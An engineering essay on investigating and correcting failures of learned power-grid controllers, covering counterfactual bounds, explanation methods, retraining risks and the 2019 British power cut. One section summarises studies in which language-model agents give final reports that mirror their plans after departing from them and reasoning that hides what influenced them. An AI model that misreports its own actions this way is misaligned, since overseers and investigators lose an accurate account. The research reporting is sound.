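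Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, calculate bounds that cover every causal model consistent with the data and allow for errors in the probabilities. In the example, if the true value of the 10 percent figure could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, the upper limit rises from 25 to 37.5 percent. Such bounds can be too wide to be useful, often running from 0 to 1, so the researchers add two assumptions about how outcomes under different actions relate. One is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined version.

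On a grid, physics can justify a stronger assumption. A connected reactor lowers the voltage, so conditions that cause an overvoltage trip with the reactor connected should also cause one with it disconnected. This assumption supports 25 percent rather than zero.

Lally and colleagues also search for the smallest set of changed actions that would have led to a better outcome under every model they consider. This could help engineers find which decisions mattered when a controller made dozens before a blackout. The method requires a finite list of possible states, so engineers would have to sort voltages into bands. In the reactor case, a band from 1.05 to 1.10 would group a safe voltage with one just below the trip level.

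### What a simulator can support

A simulator has to reproduce the recorded event before engineers can use it to test alternatives. The task force's model of the 2003 blackout advanced in steps of a quarter of a cycle, or 240 steps per second, and closely matched the recordings up to 16:10:40. For later events, the task force offered its best hypotheses and warned that they might never be completely provable.

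In the model, disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before a critical line tripped at 16:05:57 reduced that line's loading from 120 to 101 percent of its rating and raised the voltage at one end from 90.8 to 95.9 percent of normal. The task force concluded that disconnecting this load could have averted the blackout. It was more cautious about the relays that tripped other overloaded lines within seconds. Without those trips, the lines might have stayed in service for another 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something below, but the delay depended on wind and on the clearance below every span, which no model could predict.

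Another of its findings shows why simulating only the electrical side can mislead. The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio tripped at 14:02. According to the model, this had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area, so an electrical but-for test would rule it out as a cause. But the monitoring software at MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability in the region, still treated the line as connected. The mismatch stopped the software from reaching a solution, and MISO could not fully see how precarious FirstEnergy's position was. A disconnected line can similarly affect a learned controller through the controller's inputs, so a counterfactual replay has to simulate the sensors, the communication links and the policy as well as the grid.

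Even a simulator that matches the recorded event may be wrong about the alternative, because a different action may take the grid into conditions the recordings don't cover. In the reactor case, the simulated voltage at the substation may be accurate while the generators' relays measure a different voltage behind a transformer, as in the Granada trip. Suppose the relays' voltage is 2 percent higher than the substation's. Before the switching, the relays measured about 1.091, so the generators stayed connected. With the reactor left in, they would have measured almost exactly 1.10, and the simulator could not reliably predict whether the generators would trip.

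A single number would hide this, so engineers should report a range and the assumptions behind it. Suppose the short-circuit strength could be anywhere from 4,000 to 6,000 MVA. The reactor then accounts for between 0.033 and 0.050 of the recorded voltage of 1.118, and without its removal the voltage would have been

1.118 − 0.050 = 1.068 to 1.118 − 0.033 = 1.085

If the recorder may also be off by 0.005 in either direction, the range widens to 1.063 to 1.090, still below 1.10. A simulation that ignored the recorded 1.118 and allowed for any outside rise between 0 and 0.04 would give a range of 1.07 to 1.11, which includes both outcomes.

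Some conclusions hold across a wide range of assumptions. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the official report's finding that Spain and Portugal would still have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values" (inertia here means the energy stored in spinning machines). Readers can therefore accept the finding without agreeing on the exact inertia that day.

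When the range includes both outcomes, the right finding may be that nobody can tell which would have occurred. Albustami and Taha's method places bounds on missing data and has a separate category for plants whose relay settings or measurements are too uncertain to call them safe. In their tests, which included a 2,000-bus model that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, no plant that the method declared safe tripped within the period examined. The tests used simulated grids, so they don't show how well the method would work with the gaps in a utility's actual data. *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, a US national laboratory analysis by Lara, Kroposki and colleagues, deals with uncertainty by labelling facts separately from informed opinions.

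Engineers should be careful about turning such a range into a probability. If 90 of 100 simulations end without a trip, that 90 percent depends partly on which combinations of values they chose to run. In the reactor case, they could report that leaving the reactor in service would have kept the substation's voltage between 1.06 and 1.09 per unit. The generators would have stayed connected if their relays measure the voltage there, but might have tripped if the relays measure it at a point where it is 2 percent higher. The plant's owner can find out which applies by checking where the relays are connected.

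## Opacity and methods of explanation

Replaying the reactor decision would show that an old voltage reading changed the policy's choice, but not how the network turned a reading of 0.98 into an order to switch the reactor out, or why training produced a network that does this. Researchers have developed methods for studying both questions, and a few groups have tried them on grid controllers. But an investigator should first ask why the controller is hard to understand, because a document may resolve the difficulty without an experiment.

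### Three kinds of opacity

**Withheld logic**, such as the code inside most commercial inverters, can be read only by the manufacturer. An investigator can ask for the source code and settings under a confidentiality agreement, or ask the manufacturer's engineers to reproduce the event on a test bench. Whether the manufacturer has to agree depends on the purchase contract and the regulator's powers.

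**Logic too complicated to follow** can be inspected, but nobody can keep track of it all. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) built two readable versions of a substation-switching policy. One was a decision tree with 199 nodes, which reaches an action through a chain of yes-or-no questions. The other was a random forest of 100 such trees, with 190,628 nodes in total. To trace one decision, an investigator would follow at most 18 questions in the single tree, which an engineer could check in an afternoon, but could have to follow about 3,500 in the forest.

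When a controller's learned behaviour has no written rationale, it is opaque even to the people who trained the controller and have all its files. If an investigator demands the reason for an action, someone will have to invent one afterwards. It is more useful to demand a working copy of the archived policy, the training material, and time to experiment.

One product can be opaque in all three ways, and its manufacturer may confuse them. For example, the manufacturer might say that nobody can explain a neural network when the missing evidence is an ordinary file, such as the reward code.

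### Three questions in "why did it act?"

An investigator who asks why a controller acted as it did may want to know which inputs changed the action, which internal computation produced it, or why training produced that computation. Each question needs a different experiment: changing the inputs, changing values inside the network, or retraining the controller under altered conditions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, make the same distinction for language models. They use "explanation" only for claims about behaviour that can be tested with experiments on the input, not for claims about internal computation or training data.

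An analysis of inputs in the ISO New England experiment could have found which voltages led to each movement of the transformer switches, but not that the reward ignored the wear on them. Only retraining the controller with a changed reward could test that.

### Dividing credit among the inputs

Input attribution gives each input a share of the credit for an action. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. The earlier toy controller, with h = 0.5a + b and a threshold of 6, wrongly chose B's reactor when A was at 1.060 and B at 1.040 (a = 6, b = 4, h = 7).

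1. The engineer chooses a baseline to represent ordinary conditions. If both voltages are usually 1.020, the baseline h is 3.
2. The engineer changes one input at a time to its recorded value. Changing A raises h from 3 to 5, and then changing B raises it to 7.
3. The engineer repeats this in every possible order and averages each input's effect. Here A and B get 2 each.

The shares always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output:

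Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

This is a useful check on the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the individual shares are right. If B's voltage is usually 1.040, the baseline h is 5, A's share is still 2, and B's share is zero. The decision is the same, but A now gets all the credit. An attribution therefore means little unless the engineer also reports the baseline.

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) applied the method to a learned voltage controller on a simulated 33-bus distribution network. The controller had 37 inputs, so an exact calculation would need about 137 billion combinations of inputs. The researchers sampled 80 per decision. They took their baseline from states the grid reached under random actions, which may not resemble normal operation.

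They then tested the attributions. For each highly ranked voltage, they changed the load at that bus to bring the voltage closer to 1.00, solved the power flow again, and ran the policy on the result. If the action changed, they counted the attribution as faithful. Averaged over the three top-ranked inputs, the action changed 66 percent of the time. The rate was 52 percent under light load and 81 percent under critical load.

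Solving the power flow again is good practice because it gives the policy voltages that could occur together. But changing one load also changes the neighbouring voltages, and one of those may have changed the action. Jadhav and colleagues also report no comparison with buses chosen at random, and under critical load perhaps almost any correction would have changed the action. The 81 percent therefore does not measure the share of explanations that were correct.

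In a separate comparison, one language model turned the output of three attribution methods into prose, and another graded it from 1 to 5. LIME fits a simple formula to the policy's behaviour near one observation, while gradient saliency measures how strongly the policy's output responds to a tiny change in each input.

| Method | Grade for the prose | Faithful, all loads | Faithful, critical load |
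|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 4.08 | 65% | 74% |
| LIME | 3.96 | 53% | 67% |
| Gradient saliency | 3.72 | 46% | 50% |

LIME's explanations failed the physical test more often than those from Shapley values, but they read almost as well, so a reader could not have detected the higher failure rate from the prose.

To show why background knowledge helps the language model, Jadhav and colleagues say that bus 24 is downstream of bus 17, so a capacitor at bus 24 can support that part of the network. But in the standard layout of this test network, bus 17 is the last bus on the main feeder and bus 24 is on a separate branch. A language model that used this statement could write a fluent explanation with the wrong physics.

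Attribution is more convincing when engineers can check it against a known answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Power Systems* (2022) used Shapley values to recover the change in a line's flow when a bus injects more power. Engineers can calculate this standard quantity independently, but they have no such reference for a policy's preferences.

An investigator also needs the attribution for the disputed decision rather than an average over many decisions, because an input that rarely matters may still have determined the one decision that caused a trip. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) calculates both for an industrial compressed-air system.

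### A tree that imitates the policy

A second approach replaces the network with something an engineer can read. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) describes the basic procedure: run the trained network on many states, record its choices, and train a decision tree to predict them. Engineers then measure fidelity, the share of N new states in which tree and policy choose the same action:

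Fidelity = (number of matching actions) / N

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), which isn't about power grids, measures it this way on 20,000 state-action pairs held out from training.

Dmitruka and Freivalds trained their tree on a simulated grid of 14 substations, using only states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit. The tree chose the policy's top-ranked action in 78.3 percent of test states and one of the policy's top three in 99.9 percent. The larger forest matched the top-ranked action in only 63.3 percent of test states.

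The policy used a few of its 219 actions far more often than the rest, so a tree that always chose the most common action would also have matched it fairly often. The paper gives no score for such a tree, so the 78.3 percent agreement between its tree and the policy is hard to judge. The two still disagreed in more than a fifth of stressed states.

Even where the network and the tree agreed, they may have done so for different reasons. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input in turn to see how much each controller depended on it. The network depended mainly on line loadings, and the tree on which busbar each element was connected to. Busbar connections help determine line loadings, and rankings of related inputs need caution. Still, an investigator who used the tree to explain the network's action could cite an input that had little effect on the network.

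The tree also performed better, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network. That is a good reason to install the tree, but it also confirms that the tree is a different controller. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* similarly reports that a tree extracted from a load-shedding policy outperformed the original. Each node in that tree can test several inputs together, for example whether a weighted sum of voltages is below a threshold.

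### The smallest change that alters the action

A minimal-change explanation identifies how little would have had to be different for the controller to act otherwise. Software looks for an alternative observation c close to the recorded observation x that produces the desired action y:

minimise loss(f(c), y) + λ × distance(c, x)

The number λ sets how much closeness matters. *Restoring Feasibility in Power Grid Optimization* (2025) describes a version that also favours changing few inputs and returns several different alternatives.

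In the toy controller, lowering B from 1.040 to 1.030 would bring h down to 6, and the controller would choose A's reactor. Lowering A from 1.060 to 1.040 would do the same. The second answer shows that a higher voltage at A makes the controller less likely to use A's own reactor, which an engineer would recognise as a defect. The first answer is equally true but less helpful, since nothing suggests that B's voltage was wrong. Small changes like these show where the policy's decision boundary lies, but an engineer still has to judge whether it is in a sensible place.

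Fritz and Bukhsh (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation*, use counterfactual explanations to answer questions such as why a generator wasn't dispatched. They search for the smallest changes in demand that would have altered the result, using a conventional optimisation program with written constraints. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that relatively little research applies such explanations to reinforcement learning. No published study is known to have applied them to a learned grid controller.

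### Looking inside the network

To learn which computation produced an action, engineers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it runs. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from these activations, such as whether the next action will be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) warns that probes do not guarantee a causal link. The network may contain the information a probe detects without using it.

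Activation patching tests whether a policy network uses the information in a given unit. In a case where the policy switched out a reactor after receiving an old voltage reading of 0.98 instead of the true value of 1.07, engineers run the policy on both values and save the activations. They then repeat the 0.98 run but replace one unit's activation with its value from the 1.07 run. If the policy now leaves the reactor in, that unit carries part of the reading's effect. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), which uses six kinds of intervention to study a chess-playing model, points out that replacing an activation can have side effects, so a result that holds under only one kind of intervention is weak evidence.

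The voltage policy that Jadhav and colleagues trained has only 128 hidden units, so an engineer could patch them one at a time. No known study has done this for a grid controller, and the best evidence comes from much larger language models.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a web-browsing agent that tried to use a nonexistent button in 32.6 percent of 2,071 actions. Given one such action and one valid action, a probe could tell them apart about 80 percent of the time before the agent had written anything. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe had found corrected 85 percent of the invalid actions but spoiled 7 percent of the valid ones.

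That repair is impressive, but it is only a partial explanation. Slightly changing how the prompt listed the available actions removed much of the effect. When Aghzal and colleagues adjusted particular components instead, the best combination corrected only 8.9 percent. They concluded that the computation was spread across many parts of the network.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour. They gave an AI agent a transcript and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did. The agent did no better with any of three such tools than with the transcript alone, although all three had helped to find deliberately implanted behaviours in earlier research. The agent could only read activations, not change them, so the result doesn't count against patching. But it is a reason not to assume that a unit's label, such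 as "low voltage detected", identifies the cause of an action.

### When a language model gives its own reasons

A language-model agent can produce reasons for its actions in plain English, both before it acts and when someone asks afterwards. Several recent studies have compared such reasons with what influenced the model, but none used grid agents.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of written reasoning changed a model's chance of reaching its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, two sentences began by mentioning a possible error. The first made no difference, while the second raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models that read the text were only partly able to identify the important steps.

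Whether a model's reasoning acknowledges what influenced its answer also depends on where the information came from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models hints about a user's preferences. Among answers that followed the hint, they measured how often the reasoning acknowledged the decision to follow it. Every model acknowledged it less often, by 8 to 77 percentage points, when the hint came from a software tool than when it came in the user's message. A grid agent receives most of its measurements through tools, but the hints concerned matters such as politics and ethics, so the gap could be quite different for voltage readings.

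Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that the main inconsistency in poker-playing agents was between their reasoning and their stated decisions. In about a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, Claude Haiku estimated the inputs correctly but contradicted a rule it had just stated. For DeepSeek, the figure was 8 percent.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan. A summary can reasonably omit some actions, but this tendency to resemble the plan is more serious, because an investigator most needs an accurate account when an agent has done something unplanned.

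Using another language model to check the report may not help. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared their automated checker with a person on a sample of 99 claims. The checker accepted 66 as supported by the log and the person accepted 36, so the researchers drew no conclusions from the checker's verdicts.

A model can also explain itself by naming a change to the input that would have altered its answer, which researchers can check by making the change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave more accurate explanations of this kind, but that prompting with a rationale made the explanations more similar to human ones and less faithful.

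### Should only readable models control the grid?

One way to avoid misleading explanations is to use models that people can understand without them. Rudin made an early case for using such models in high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation that always matched the black box would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models have to be less accurate.

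The grid evidence supports the first premise well. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds fitted made different choices from the network and used different inputs.

The evidence that interpretable controllers perform as well as opaque ones is mixed. In one study, a decision tree beat the neural network it was compared with, but the researchers had trained the network only briefly and describe it as not fully optimised. Zetto and colleagues note that rule-based and brute-force programs took several top-three places in RTE's contests, though learned controllers won others. In their experiments, a search that simulated possible actions without learned guidance reached an average of 7,220 steps out of 8,064, compared with 7,486 for their baseline with learned guidance. An investigator can rerun such a search and see which futures it compared. These results come from a grid with 14 substations,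 and there is no known equivalent for a grid with thousands of buses.

Engineers may also lose performance when they convert a network into a tree. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* by training the tree itself, so engineers can read the same tree that controls the system.

A third premise, that people can understand a model they can read, does not always hold. The grid tree first checks which busbar a certain element is connected to, and the most common answer leads towards rearranging substation 8. A learned tree is simple enough for an engineer to follow this rule and test it against physics, but it comes with no explanation of why the rule should hold. Written logic can also fail, as it did when inverters misread the frequency during the Blue Cut Fire.

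The opposing view is that thorough testing and strict limits on a controller's actions are enough. Utilities already rely on relays whose internal code they have never read. Engineers test them by injecting currents and comparing each relay's response with its settings. These tests can cover most of a relay function's range because it has few inputs, but a voltage controller with 37 inputs has 10³⁷ possible observations even if each input takes only ten values. Tests also have to measure the right thing. In one of Dmitruka and Freivalds's scenarios, the tree counted as successful because it kept the grid running to the end, but it briefly loaded a line to more than 120 percent of its limit.

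Limits on actions work best when each action is small and reversible. A controller that can change a transformer's setting only one step at a time gives operators a chance to recover. Limits are much weaker when an ordinary permitted action can do harm, as in the reactor case, or when the harm comes from doing nothing. They also do little to help investigators find out what went wrong.

The evidence justifies asking the owner of an opaque controller to build a readable one and run both through the same tests, but it doesn't justify banning every opaque controller from the grid. If the readable controller does as well, the owner gains nothing by using the opaque one and makes any later investigation harder. If the readable controller does worse, the opaque one, with tight limits, may be the better choice for small, reversible actions. The case for using an opaque controller is weakest in emergency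 load shedding, where a wrong action cuts off customers before anyone can intervene.

### When an explanation becomes a finding

An investigator should treat every explanation as a hypothesis, whether it comes from Shapley values, a decision tree or the agent itself. An explanation becomes a finding only after it correctly predicts the result of an experiment that could have contradicted it.

Karvonen and colleagues investigated why the language model Gemma misdescribed a piece of code that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it, in which case neutral names should prevent the error. When they changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. They also keep the edits that had little effect, to test whether an explanation predicts those results too.

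In the reactor case, the hypothesis might be that the policy switched the reactor out because the local voltage reading was low. Before running any tests, the investigator writes down two predictions. The first is that if the investigator corrects the local reading to 1.07, the policy will leave the reactor in. The second is that if the investigator keeps the old local reading and changes a distant substation's reading by the same amount, the policy will still switch the reactor out. If the first prediction fails, the explanation is wrong. If only the second fails, the local reading mattered, but the policy was also sensitive to a reading that the explanation left out.

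Passing both tests would support a claim about inputs. A claim that a particular part of the neural network was responsible requires patching or a similar intervention, and a claim about the reward or training data requires a new training run, preferably several, because results vary between runs. Until someone has done the relevant experiment, the explanation belongs in the investigation file as a lead.

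## Corrective action after a diagnosis

Once investigators have confirmed why a device acted wrongly, its owner has to correct the problem and show that the correction worked. This is routine for a relay, but repairing a learned controller may be easier than finding out what else the repair changed.

### What a plan must contain

NERC defines a corrective action plan as a list of actions, with a timetable, to remedy a specific problem. PRC-004 lets the owner decide how widely to check whether the plan applies to its other protection systems. In one of the standard's examples, a relay misoperated because of a bug in version 2 of its firmware, the software built into the device. The owner installed version 3 and found twelve relays across its system running version 2. It updated nine to version 3 and the other three to version 3.01, which the manufacturer had since released.

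An owner may also justify not correcting a problem. In another example, brief disturbances tripped a relay when a transformer was switched on. Engineers could have made the relay less sensitive, but studies showed that it might then fail to operate during power swings.

Under PRC-004, a plan is complete when the owner has carried out every action listed, with no separate test of whether the misoperation could recur. For wind, solar and battery plants, NERC's PRC-030 adds some outside scrutiny by requiring the owner to send its plan, or its reasons for not making one, to the grid operators concerned, and to tell the reliability coordinator when the plan changes or is complete. For whole events, NERC's *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015) calls for follow-up plans that name the company responsible, so that others can track progress.

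The relay on line A had a setting of 5 ohms instead of 0.5. To correct it, an engineer recalculates the value, a colleague checks it, and a technician loads it and reads the file back. The technician then injects currents and voltages that imitate faults at different distances. The relay should trip immediately at 0.45 ohms, but not at 0.55 or 3. These tests are short because the setting has one known effect. The engineers also check coordination with neighbouring relays and search the company's files for other settings that came from the same faulty calculation.

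### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

Even conventional wind farm control software is harder to check than a relay setting. At 16:52 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400 kV line in Hertfordshire, and protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, describes what followed in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The Hornsea offshore wind farm cut its output from 799 to 62 MW, and a steam turbine producing 244 MW at the Little Barford gas plant disconnected. Small generators also tripped, bringing the loss to about 1,500 MW, but the system operator held reserves for only 1,000 MW. After a second turbine tripped at Little Barford, the frequency fell below 48.8 Hz and automatic load shedding cut off 1.15 million customers, all of whom had power again within 45 minutes.

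Ørsted, which operates Hornsea, gave its account in *Appendices to the Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), published by National Grid ESO, then the system operator. The fault set off an oscillation that the wind farm's controls did not damp enough. The voltage on the cables between turbines fell from 34 kV to 20 kV, and overcurrent protection shut down the turbines in two of the three sections within 107 milliseconds. Ten minutes earlier, a 2 percent voltage change had caused a similar oscillation, which died away without loss of output.

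Ørsted first blamed a reactive compensator, a device that supports voltage, but later concluded that it had worked as designed. According to National Grid ESO, the turbine controllers had reacted incorrectly while using the manufacturer's standard settings. A transformer and an offshore circuit were also out of service, which weakened the wind farm's internal network and contributed to the failure.

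The manufacturer already had a software update ready. Its modelling had predicted oscillations at the wind farm's full capacity of 1,200 MW, but nobody had expected them at 799 MW. Ørsted and the manufacturer installed the update on 10 August, ahead of schedule. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by a committee of government, regulator and industry, gives the planned date as 14 August, while Ofgem gives 13 August.

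Less than a month later, National Grid ESO reported that the turbines' behaviour now showed that their control system would withstand any future event in line with the rules. A few weeks of stable operation is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Ørsted had also reconfigured the internal network, so engineers can't tell from the observations how much the software contributed. They could separate the two effects by simulating the same voltage dip with the old and new software in both network arrangements.

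Britain later tightened its testing rules. Ofgem's *Compliance Processes and Modelling amendments following 9th August Power Disruption* (2022) approved changes to the Grid Code, the technical rules for connecting to the transmission network. According to a National Grid ESO summary, the changes include repeat simulations for foreseeable running arrangements and confirmation of compliance every five years. A learned controller could go through many versions in five years, so its owner would also need to repeat the simulations after each retraining.

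### Six remedies for a learned controller

| Remedy | Evidence that it worked | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the input | A known voltage applied at the sensor reaches the policy accurately and on time | The policy may have adapted to late or biased data during training |
| Tighten the safety layer | The layer blocks the recorded bad action and allows recorded good ones | It may block an action that the grid needs in an emergency |
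| Restrict the operating range | Control passes to a fallback as soon as conditions leave the range | Hand-overs may come when the grid is already under stress |
| Return to an earlier version | The restored files match their hashes, and the old policy handles the failed case | Defects that the newer version had corrected come back |
| Retrain the policy | The new policy handles the failed case and variants it has not seen | Potentially any other decision |
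| Install a conventional controller | Tests confirm its written thresholds and delays | Performance may fall, and neighbouring controllers face a different partner |

In the reactor case, the controller acted on a 20-second-old voltage reading of 0.98 per unit when the true value was 1.07. The obvious remedy is to repair the communication link. Engineers might also program the controller to reject readings more than five seconds old. But if readings normally arrive every four seconds, one lost message can leave the controller with a reading almost eight seconds old. The controller would then often reject its input, and the engineers would have to decide what it should do when that happens.

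A stricter safety layer might not help. Suppose it blocks any action that it predicts will raise the voltage above 1.05. Removing the reactor adds about 0.04, so a layer that uses the same outdated reading predicts 1.02 and allows the action. With an independent measurement of 1.07, it would predict 1.11 and block the action. Replacing the policy would not have helped either, since the conventional rule selected the same action.

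Restricting a controller's operating range works only if the limits account for the conditions that cause the failure. At Hornsea, engineers expected instability at high output, but it also depended on the state of the internal network. Similarly, an owner that restricted a learned controller by voltage alone could fail to prevent errors caused by an unfamiliar combination of line outages.

An owner may decide against going back to an earlier software version, as happened with the trains stranded by the 2019 power cut. About 60 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz. According to the train operator's account in National Grid ESO's appendices, drivers could restart the trains that had older software. A newer version had removed that option, so about 30 trains had to wait for a technician with a laptop. The operator and the manufacturer, Siemens, planned a patch instead of going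 back to the old software, because they feared that going back would severely reduce the number of trains available.

Returning a learned controller to an earlier policy may create a new fault. If the code that prepares the measurements has changed since that policy was in service, the policy may receive them in the wrong order. Engineers therefore have to restore the matching version of the code along with the policy and test them together.

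### Why retraining can break something else

Retraining changes weights that many decisions share. In the toy controller with two substations, lowering one weight corrected a wrong choice of reactor and caused another. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed the same effect on a larger scale in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. When they used ordinary training to teach a network several image-recognition tasks in turn, its accuracy on the first task fell as it learned the later ones. Accuracy fell much less when they made the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks harder to change.

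Retraining a grid policy only on the disturbance it mishandled risks changing decisions it previously got right. Mixing that disturbance with the original training scenarios should reduce the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy will keep all of those decisions.

Other kinds of repair can have side effects too. The change to the web-browsing agent's activations corrected 85 percent of invalid actions and spoiled 7 percent of valid ones. It reduced errors overall only because about a third of the agent's actions were invalid. If a grid controller made one error in 1,000 decisions, a repair with the same rates would, on average, correct less than one error and cause about 70 over those 1,000 decisions.

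A regression test checks whether retraining has introduced new failures. Engineers run the old and new policies on archived disturbances and on ordinary days, then examine every decision that changed. Comparing only total scores can miss new failures. The Jiangsu voltage policy, for example, failed 21 of 1,000 cases. A retrained version might fail only 10, but all 10 could be cases that the old version handled correctly.

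Even a perfect result has limited force when the archive is small. If a policy passes N independent tests, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at the 95 percent level satisfies

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / N

A policy that passes tests on all 30 archived disturbances could still fail in up to about 10 percent of similar cases. With 300 disturbances, the limit falls to about 1 percent. These limits assume that future disturbances will resemble those in the archive, which may not hold after the grid changes. Engineers also have to keep the test cases out of the training data. If they retrain repeatedly until the policy passes, they are in effect training on the test.

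The archive is also limited to the conditions that followed the old policy's actions. Once the new policy acts differently, the recorded measurements no longer show what it would receive next, so engineers need to simulate the rest of the disturbance. A regression test can therefore reveal damage caused by a repair but can't rule it out.

### Extent of condition

If an owner installs one policy at 50 sites, a defect in its weights exists at all 50. Whether it causes a failure depends on local conditions. Suppose those conditions occur at each site with a probability of 1 percent a year, independently of the other sites. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then

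1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

A shared trigger is the greater danger. If all 50 controllers receive data through one communication network and that network freezes, they could all make the same error at once.

Conventional protection settings had been only partly corrected before the 2019 power cut. Many small generators still had protection that disconnected them when the frequency changed faster than 0.125 Hz per second, and an estimated 350 to 430 MW of them tripped together. At least another 200 MW tripped when the frequency fell to 49 Hz. Ofgem thought it possible that some owners had never made the 2010 change to their frequency settings. National Grid ESO explained in its appendices that a programme after a 2008 power cut had dealt with more than 4 GW of generation, and that the remainder had seemed too small to justify the effort. A corrective programme therefore needs a list of the sites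 still awaiting correction.

Separately trained copies are harder to assess. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the random seed. The average learning curves for two groups of five runs differed so much that they appeared to come from different distributions. If 50 sites each have their own trained policy, a defect at one site justifies testing the other 49 but doesn't prove that they share it. Copies that share a simulator, a reward or input code could still have a common fault, so owners need a record of what went into each policy as well as its version number.

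If the repair has a defect of its own, replacing all 50 policies overnight would install it at every site. Updating a few sites first limits that risk, but neighbouring controllers will run different versions for a while, so engineers have to test that combination too.

Under PRC-004, an owner has to consider only its own equipment. If a vendor has sold the same policy to five utilities and it fails at one, the other four may not hear about it. After the 2019 power cut, E3C undertook to send the lessons to other generators, but a voluntary circular is a poor substitute for requiring the vendor to notify every customer.

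### Who investigates, and with what access

NERC's standards do not mention weights or training data, so an investigator's access depends largely on contracts and general legal powers.

| Investigator | Code and weights | Training data and reward | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment owner | Usually has the installed files, but perhaps not in readable form | Has them only if it did the training or its contract provides them | May have to pay for the damage |
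| Vendor | Has both | Has them if it did the training | Lacks recordings from the rest of the grid and has a product to defend |
| Grid operator | Has to ask the owner | Has to ask the owner or vendor | Its own decisions may be in question |
| Regional body | Can request records from the companies it oversees | Its powers may not reach the vendor | Depends on what the owner holds |
| Independent panel | Depends on the law or on cooperation | Depends on the law or on cooperation | May receive too little to reach a finding |

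The 2019 inquiry shows how legal powers can help an investigation. Three days after the power cut, Ofgem asked National Grid ESO for an "independently produced" report, although the operator's own reserves and procedures were also in question. The operator relied on Ørsted to explain Hornsea's behaviour, and Ørsted's report described the software update as a performance improvement that it had already agreed with the manufacturer. Ofgem then used its statutory powers and found that earlier modelling had suggested problems with the voltage control system, and that Ørsted had not discussed these problems with the operator. It also found that the operator had a limited understanding of Hornsea's controls.

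Even the owner of equipment can lack access to its settings. Ofgem received information that some small generators may have internal settings, configured by the manufacturer, that their owners do not know about. The owner of a learned controller could easily be in the same position.

Ofgem's inquiry both investigated causes and enforced rules. The owners of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a redress scheme. Ofgem made no formal legal determination and acknowledged that some parties disagreed about the extent of any breaches, so the payments don't establish who was legally at fault.

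Aviation keeps accident investigation and liability further apart. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which sets the international rules, the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. US law bars litigants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in civil suits for damages, but they can use factual reports by its investigators. Engineers have less reason to withhold a doubtful test result if they don't expect their statements to be used in a lawsuit. A technical inquiry can also report a probable cause without meeting a court's standard of proof.

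One objection to separating technical investigation from enforcement is that it can protect companies from the consequences of their mistakes, and that voluntary cooperation may leave out the most damaging evidence. Ofgem used its enforcement powers to obtain its information about the modelling. For learned controllers, it would be better to give a technical investigator compulsory access to code, weights and training material, and have a separate body gather its own evidence and decide on penalties. Confidentiality rules could protect trade secrets while still allowing the findings to be shared with other users of the same control policy.

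### When no cause is found

Ofgem criticised National Grid ESO for letting both plants reconnect without taking adequate steps to determine why they had failed. Hornsea reconnected after its owner confirmed that it had removed the faulted equipment from service, but before the full analysis was complete. At Little Barford, nobody established why the turbine's speed sensors had disagreed. E3C attributes the lack of an explanation to limited data.

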